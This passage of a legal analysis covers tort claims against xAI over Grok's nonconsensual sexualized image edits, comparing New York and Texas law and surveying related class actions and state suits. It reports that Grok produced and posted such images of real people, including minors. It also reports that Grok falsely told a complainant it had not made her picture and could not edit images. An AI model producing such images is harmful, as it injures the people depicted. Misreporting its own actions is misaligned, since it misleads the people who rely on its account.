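| Manufacturing defect | Product departed from its design | Essentially the same | Little change |
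| Failure to warn | An adequate warning would have prevented the harm | Broadly similar | Little change |
| Negligence | Sometimes allows damages for distress alone | No general duty to avoid causing distress through carelessness | Much weaker |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct that causes severe distress | Similar elements, but only if no other legal remedy fits | Weaker, with a longer deadline |
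| Public nuisance | Interference with a public right, and special injury | Broadly similar, with little authority on products | Uncertain, but not clearly weaker |
| Unjust enrichment | A separate claim, though often a duplicate | Courts disagree about whether it is a separate claim | Somewhat weaker |
| Deceptive business practices | Statute against misleading consumers | Different consumer statute, for people who seek or buy goods or services | Depends on her subscription |
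| Violation of statutory privacy rights | Civil Rights Law | New York statute unavailable; Texas has its own privacy claims | Her lawyers would have to replace it |

### The safer design that Texas requires

Texas's product liability statute requires a plaintiff who alleges a design defect to prove that there was a "safer alternative design". That alternative must have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control. It also must be one that would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. The plaintiff must also show that the original design was unreasonably dangerous.

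New York already expects proof of a feasible safer design, so the Texas requirement is a smaller change than it sounds. The main difference is that a Texas jury could not treat the alternative design as one factor among several. St. Clair would lose the claim if her expert failed to prove that alternative, however dangerous Grok was.

A filter that checks edited images before Grok posts them could satisfy the statute, since a significant reduction in risk is enough. Her expert would need error rates to show that the filter would leave Grok useful as an image editor, and a New York jury would want to see the same rates.

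Moving to Texas would not remove St. Clair's other difficulties with product law. The statute defines a safer design by the risk of personal injury, property damage or death, so xAI could argue that distress alone does not qualify. In *Way v. Boy Scouts of America* (1993), a boy had died in a rifle accident after reading a magazine supplement about shooting, and a Texas appeals court held that the ideas in the supplement were not a product. In Texas too, St. Clair would have to distinguish Grok's software from its pictures. Being a bystander should not hurt her, because Texas has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Darryl v. Ford Motor Co.* (1969).

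### *Boyles v. Kerr* and careless harm

The facts of Texas's leading case on negligent infliction of emotional distress closely resemble St. Clair's. In 1985 Dan Boyles, who was 17, secretly filmed himself having sex with 19-year-old Susan Kerr and showed the tape to friends. Gossip about it followed her to university. By the end of the trial, negligent infliction was her only remaining claim, and the jury awarded her $1 million, half of it in punitive damages.

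The Texas Supreme Court overturned the award in *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993). It held that Texas law imposes no general duty not to cause emotional distress carelessly. A plaintiff can recover for distress only if the defendant breached some other duty, such as the duty not to invade her privacy. The court sent the case back for a new trial so that Kerr could pursue a different theory.

xAI could argue that if Kerr had no negligence claim over a real sexual recording, St. Clair has none over fabricated pictures. She could reply that she is suing a company over an unsafe service that caused foreseeable harm, whereas Boyles was an individual who had betrayed her trust. But the court's reasoning was about the type of injury, and St. Clair's injury is of the same type. Without physical harm or another recognized duty, her negligence claim would probably fail under Texas law.

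New York law also makes it hard to recover for distress alone, but it can allow recovery in unusual cases where the distress is clearly genuine. That exception matters to St. Clair because her reports to X support her negligence claim more than her other claims. In Texas, her lawyers would do better to use those reports to show intent or recklessness.

### An intentional tort for rare cases

Texas recognizes intentional infliction of emotional distress but treats it as a last resort. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Zeltwanger* (2004), a saleswoman sued a drug company over her supervisor's sexual harassment. She won under a state law that capped her damages, and won millions more for intentional infliction. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the larger award, calling the tort a "gap-filler" for rare cases in which someone deliberately causes severe distress in a way so unusual that no other legal theory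 fits.

Under that rule, a plaintiff cannot use the tort when her complaint is really about another wrong, even if she would lose on that other claim or never brings it. The number of other counts in St. Clair's complaint would work against her, since xAI could cite each one as evidence that there is no gap to fill. xAI could also cite a Texas law that lets people sue over intimate images and that legislators extended to AI fakes in 2025.

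St. Clair's best reply would be that the swimwear pictures fall into the kind of gap the tort exists to fill. The pictures may be too mild for a law on intimate images and too obviously fake for defamation, and Texas does not recognize "false light", a privacy claim available in many states for publicity that gives a misleading impression of someone. xAI would say that the Texas Supreme Court deliberately rejected false light in *Cain v. Hearst* (1994), and that she should not be allowed to bring the same claim under another name.

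Texas offers St. Clair one advantage, a deadline of two years instead of one to bring this claim. The extra year would matter if the first image dates from January 2025.

### Public nuisance in Texas

The nuisance claim may change least. In *Crosstex v. Gardiner* (2016), a case about a noisy gas compressor station, the Texas Supreme Court explained that "nuisance" describes a kind of injury, and that the plaintiff must also prove the defendant caused it intentionally, negligently or through an abnormally dangerous activity. New York's highest court had said much the same in *Copart*. Texas also generally requires a private person suing over a public nuisance to show a special injury.

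*Crosstex* concerned private nuisance, and the Texas Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether a company can create a public nuisance through a product. Under Texas law, St. Clair would lose her best New York precedent, *Williams*, though xAI would also lose *Sturm, Ruger*. Arguing that xAI acted intentionally would help her, because *Boyles* might bar a nuisance claim based on negligence.

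### Money and blame

Texas law could reduce St. Clair's award if she won. Texas caps punitive damages at $200,000 or twice the plaintiff's economic losses plus up to $750,000 of her other losses, whichever is greater. If a jury found that St. Clair had lost $50,000 in income and suffered distress worth $1 million, the cap would be $100,000 plus $750,000, or $850,000. New York has no general cap of this kind, although the US Constitution forbids grossly excessive awards.

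Texas also makes it easier to blame people who are not in court. A defendant can ask the jury to assign a share of responsibility to an unknown person whose crime helped cause the harm. xAI might use this rule for the anonymous users who requested the images, if it could show their requests were criminal. St. Clair would also lose New York's exception for absent people she could not bring into the case despite a diligent effort. Like New York, Texas usually lets a defendant with half the responsibility or less pay only its own share.

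### The federal defences after a transfer

Section 230 and the First Amendment apply in every state, but a Texas federal judge follows the Fifth Circuit's interpretation of them. The Second Circuit's decision in *Force* would no longer bind the court, and *Herrick* would carry less weight. However, the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Doe v. MySpace* (2008) is also unhelpful to St. Clair. A girl lied about her age to join the social network at 13, and a man she met through it assaulted her. Her mother argued that MySpace should have had better safety measures, but the court held that Section 230 barred the negligence claims because they were really about what the two communicated through the site.

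St. Clair would answer *MySpace* as she would have answered *Herrick*, by arguing that Grok made the harmful material itself.

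## Other lawsuits that test the same claims against xAI

While St. Clair and xAI dispute whether her case belongs in Texas, other people are suing the company on many of the same claims in federal court in San Jose, California. Two of their suits are proposed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs ask to represent everyone harmed in the same way. xAI has already failed to move one of the two to Texas, so a California judge may decide whether these torts apply to Grok before any judge does so in St. Clair's case.

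Neither class action has a reported ruling on a motion to dismiss, so no court in these cases has yet ruled on product defects, negligence, nuisance or Section 230. The reported rulings concern the plaintiffs' names, a request to pause one case, and where that case should be heard.

### *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*

Rios filed the South Carolina woman's complaint on 23 January 2026, eight days after St. Clair sued. The woman had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version of it showing her in a revealing bikini. According to her *Class Action Complaint*, more than a hundred people viewed the picture before X removed it, and she lost about five hours of unpaid work dealing with it.

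She also complained to Grok, which replied that it had not made the picture and could not edit images at all. If Grok could be that wrong about its own abilities, there was probably no mechanism to enforce its assurance to St. Clair.

Three more plaintiffs have joined the case, according to KQED. An Ohio plaintiff says Grok posted at least six altered images within two days after a photograph appeared on X. A New Jersey man found two altered images of himself. Another plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe, learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to make sexual images from photographs of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, and she does not claim to have used the platform.

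Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) lists ten claims in the original complaint. Five match St. Clair's reported counts: design defect, manufacturing defect, negligence, public nuisance and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The others include defamation, which fits Doe's case better than it would fit St. Clair's because Doe is not a celebrity and her picture had no label identifying it as fake.

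California law, if it applies, would make the design claim easier to prove. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. xAI would then need evidence of how many harmless pictures a filter would block, which St. Clair's expert would have to supply in New York.

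Doe's nuisance claim asserts a public right to be free of nonconsensual deepfakes, and she says she has a special injury because she appears in one. St. Clair asks the court to draw the same distinction between the people depicted and everyone else. California courts may be more receptive to this argument. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), a California appeals court let a young girl with asthma sue over tobacco smoke in the outdoor areas of her apartment complex. It rejected the view that a person with a personal injury loses her claim because many others have suffered similar injuries. However, the girl's injury was physical, while Doe's is mainly emotional.

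Her negligence claim has the same weakness. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid carelessly causing distress, much as the Texas court did in *Boyles* that year.

### Pseudonyms, a pause and the Texas clause

xAI objected in May to the plaintiffs' use of pseudonyms, arguing that they had not shown a need for them, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*. On 30 July the court refused to make them reveal their names. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the court found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable.

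St. Clair sued under her own name and says that speaking out led to more images. The ruling may make it easier for people who are not already famous to sue. xAI still seems to have investigated these plaintiffs, because it has since described which notices were clicked on from their X accounts.

xAI then asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to send the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Federal law can require a child victim's civil suit to wait until a criminal case about the same events is over, and xAI was presumably relying on the charges against Roe's father. A pause on that ground would also have held up three plaintiffs who had nothing to do with him.

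On the transfer, xAI said the three X users each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts through June. The users' lawyers answered that xAI had changed its terms during the lawsuit and had produced no screenshot of either sign-up page. The New Jersey man had joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind him to later versions.

xAI also pointed out that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause. Some rulings of that kind carry little weight. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), the judge granted a transfer after the plaintiff failed to respond to the request.

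Pitts refused both the pause and the transfer on 28 September, Law360 reports. Published summaries of his order do not give his reasons. If he found that the plaintiffs never agreed to the clause, as another San Jose judge had found in *Skaggs* the month before, the ruling would not help St. Clair, who has conceded seeing the terms. If he held that the clause does not cover sexual images of users, the ruling would support her main argument. He may also have thought it wasteful to send three plaintiffs to Texas while Roe's claims stayed in California.

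### *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.*

The three Tennessee girls sued on 16 March 2026. The previous December, an anonymous Instagram user had warned one of them that someone she knew was sharing fake sexual images of her on Discord, a chat platform. Their *Class Action Complaint* alleges that he made the images from ordinary photographs, including some from school, and that his Discord server also held images of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him later in December. The other two plaintiffs learned from police in February that he had made images of them too.

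No one posted these images from Grok's account. Police told one girl's mother that he had used a phone app that relied on xAI's technology. The girls' lawyers believe that the app's developer bought access to Grok and that xAI's servers produced every picture.

The lawyers cite a service that xAI announced on 28 January 2026 to let other companies build on Grok Imagine. But the arrest came about a month earlier, so they will have to show that the app already had access to Grok in some other way.

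The complaint has thirteen counts. Its claims for design defect, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress and public nuisance overlap with St. Clair's. Three other counts rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child sexual abuse crimes sue for either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. According to the complaint, the class has thousands of members or more. Even 1,000 members would be owed $150 million in total at the fixed amount, and none of them would have to put a dollar amount on her distress.

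The Masha's Law claims require proof that xAI knowingly produced, distributed or possessed the material. xAI can argue that software made each picture and nobody at the company saw it. The plaintiffs allege that xAI knew people were using Grok to make such material, but a court might require proof that the company knew about particular images.

A fourth federal count accuses xAI of profiting from sex trafficking. Congress created an exception to Section 230 for some trafficking claims in 2018, but the federal appeals court for California read it narrowly in *Does v. Reddit* (2022). The court held that the exception applies only if the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, and that failing to remove abusive posts was not enough. The girls will therefore probably rely on St. Clair's argument that Section 230 doesn't protect xAI because xAI made the images.

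### The new plaintiffs and Stability AI

By the end of July, the girls' lawyers had filed an amended complaint with two more plaintiffs, whose abusers allegedly used Grok itself. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing them, says one plaintiff's stepfather turned a photograph of her at 11 into about 7,000 explicit images. An adult relative of a classmate allegedly made explicit images from a photograph of the other at 14.

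The number of images is useful evidence of negligence. A careful company would probably notice a user making thousands of sexual images from one photograph of a child, whereas xAI might explain a single image as a rare filter mistake.

xAI did report the stepfather's case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The plaintiffs allege that the report contained only the original photograph, leaving out the generated images and the internet address that could have located him. Investigators then allegedly asked xAI for that address several times and got no answer for weeks. The report could help prove knowledge, because it suggests that something at xAI had flagged the account.

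The amended complaint also alleges that, by early 2026, the center had found that police could not use 90 percent of xAI's reports because the reports did not identify users. If that is true, the 73,604 reports that xAI cites as proof of enforcement are weaker evidence than they appear.

These allegations may also fall outside Section 230. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), which binds the judges in San Jose, the federal appeals court for California let two boys pursue claims that the platform had been slow to report abuse material to the center and had poorly designed its system for users to report it. But the court held that Section 230 barred their claims that the platform had failed to remove the material.

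The new defendant, Stability AI, makes the Stable Diffusion image models and released them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The plaintiffs allege that the company trained early versions on a dataset known to contain abuse material and that developers later built undressing apps on its models. Stability AI can argue, as gun manufacturers do, that it lost control of its product once other people had it. That argument is harder for xAI to make because its model runs on its own servers.

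The plaintiffs now propose two nationwide classes, one for people harmed through Grok and one for people harmed through apps built on Stability AI's models. If the app used on the first three girls turned out to run on Stability AI's model, their claims against xAI would fail, but that would not defeat the two new plaintiffs' claims.

### Why a licensed app makes causation harder

On X, a stranger typed a request, and Grok allegedly made the picture and posted it. The original Tennessee plaintiffs describe a longer series of events:

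1. Someone the first girl knew obtained photographs of all three.
2. He put the photographs into another company's app.
3. The app sent his request to xAI's servers.
4. Grok made the picture, and the app gave it to him.
5. He uploaded the pictures to Discord and other services and traded them with strangers.

The girls have to prove the third step with technical records, whereas a reply from Grok's account shows where it came from. xAI can also blame more people. It can argue that the app's developer should have screened requests and that whoever traded the images committed a separate crime after receiving a finished file.

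xAI may compare itself to the maker of a component, which is generally not liable when another company puts a sound part into a defective product. But the girls allege that the part itself was defective. If the pictures did come from xAI's servers, a check there would have stopped them before they reached the app, and none of the trading could have followed. The additional steps therefore weaken the claim that xAI is responsible for how widely the images spread more than the claim that it should not have made them.

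### Plaintiffs without an account

The Texas clause generally binds only people who accepted xAI's terms. Roe's father may have accepted them when he used Grok, but that would not ordinarily waive his daughter's right to choose a court for a wrong he committed against her. She is also not seeking anything the terms promised. xAI could still argue that Texas would be more convenient, but it could not rely on a contract to win that argument.

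Someone without an account also avoids X's other terms, including a long-standing one meant to limit what the company owes a user to the greater of $100 or what the user paid it in the previous six months. The Tennessee plaintiffs do not claim to have had X accounts, and most of them have a further argument against the terms because they were children at the time and minors can often cancel contracts.

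A newer case shows that the company's two sets of terms can have different effects. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in the same federal district on 18 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), strangers replied to a photograph she posted on X, and Grok answered with sexualized versions, some with her hijab removed. She says X hid the images from her after she reported them but left them visible to everyone else.

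Al-Khatahtbeh says she never had an account with xAI or accepted its terms. That should defeat an argument based on xAI's contract, but she posted on X, so the defendants can still try to rely on X's terms. St. Clair had a paid X account and concedes she saw the terms, so she has the weakest position of these plaintiffs on this issue.

Al-Khatahtbeh's seven counts include design defect, failure to warn and negligence, but not public nuisance or manufacturing defect. Those omissions do little to weaken her case, because a nuisance claim would have required her to show a special injury, and a manufacturing defect is hard to find in software that did what users asked.

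### The cases compared

| | *St. Clair* | *Doe* | *Jane Doe 1* | *Al-Khatahtbeh* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the tool | Strangers on X | Other X users; Roe's father | Someone the first girl knew, through an app; two other adults, through Grok | Strangers on X |
| Plaintiff's X account | Yes, with a paid subscription | Three had one; Roe does not claim one | None claimed | Yes, but no xAI account |
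| Where the images appeared | Replies from Grok's account | Replies from Grok's account; Roe's were not on X | Discord, Telegram and elsewhere online | Replies from Grok's account |
| Tort counts shared with St. Clair | | Design and manufacturing defect, negligence, nuisance, intentional distress | Design defect, negligence, nuisance, intentional distress | Design defect, failure to warn, negligence, intentional distress |
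| Defences the facts remove or weaken | That another tool made the images, or another account posted them | The same for the X users; for Roe, the contract | The contract, and most free-speech arguments | That another tool or account was responsible, and xAI's own terms |

No plaintiff has the best facts on every issue. The Tennessee girls have the worst images and face the weakest First Amendment defense, but the first three of them have the most trouble connecting those images to xAI. St. Clair can show that Grok's account posted the images, but many of them are milder and she must overcome a contract. Roe may have the best combination of facts, since she says her father used Grok directly and she has no reported agreement with either company.

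### What a California ruling could do for St. Clair

A decision by a San Jose judge would not bind a court in New York or Texas. A ruling on Section 230 would be the easiest for St. Clair to use, because it is a federal statute and is the same in every state. A ruling on design defects would help her less if it depended on California's rule on the burden of proof.

A final judgment could have a stronger effect. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a new plaintiff to rely on a finding against a defendant who had already contested the issue and lost in another case. If a court entered judgment on a finding that Grok created the images its account posted, St. Clair could argue that xAI may not dispute that finding in her case. If xAI won on that issue instead, it could not use the ruling against her, because she would not have had a chance to argue the issue.

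That could change if she became a class member. Doe wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in sexualized or revealing deepfakes made and shared without their consent, and St. Clair fits that description. The image allegedly made from a photograph of her at 14 also appears to fit the class that the Tennessee girls first proposed. If a judge approved either class for damages, she would have to opt out to keep the result of that case from binding her own claims.

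### Suits by cities and states

The City of Baltimore sued X, SpaceX and two xAI companies on 24 March 2026, seeking civil penalties and an injunction under its consumer protection ordinance (*Complaint*, 2026). According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city claims that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people. Other plaintiffs cite advertisements that promised the opposite. xAI can point out this inconsistency, although a company can advertise safety to one audience and "spicy" pictures to another.

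Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November with separate suits under their own consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and the return of any profits. The state alleges that X misled the public in January when it announced limits on editing photographs of real people, because users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and website. This matches what St. Clair said at the time.

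Virginia also alleges that Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "girl" as a sign that someone was underage. If those instructions applied to Grok's edits on X, they could help explain the picture made from St. Clair's childhood photograph.

xAI, which has changed its name again to SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that prosecutors should pursue them. This is the defence Musk offered in January.

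Government consumer protection claims avoid several obstacles that St. Clair faces. A government suing over misleading statements does not have to show that Grok is a product or that anyone was physically injured, and it has not agreed to sue in Texas. Section 230 gives xAI little protection for its own announcements, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But the penalties go to the government, and a judge could find that X misled its users without deciding whether Grok's design was defective. Such a ruling would directly help only St. Clair's deceptive-practices count.

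Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon sued under statutes that set penalties for false claims. They could have tried public nuisance instead, since governments do not need to show a special injury. California's attorney general used that claim against OpenAI in November over an attack by the company's AI agents, as Bot Mutiny reports.

Virginia's and Oregon's suits may also stay in state court. Baltimore sued xAI in a local court, but *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the case moved to federal court in May. Under the rule that let xAI move St. Clair's case, a city can count as a citizen of a state but a state cannot, so xAI would need another legal basis to move the two states' cases.

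The US Justice Department backed xAI's unsuccessful request for an injunction against Minnesota's ban on undressing tools, according to Klasfeld (2026) in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. An appeals court has since paused the ban while xAI appeals, Bot Mutiny reports.
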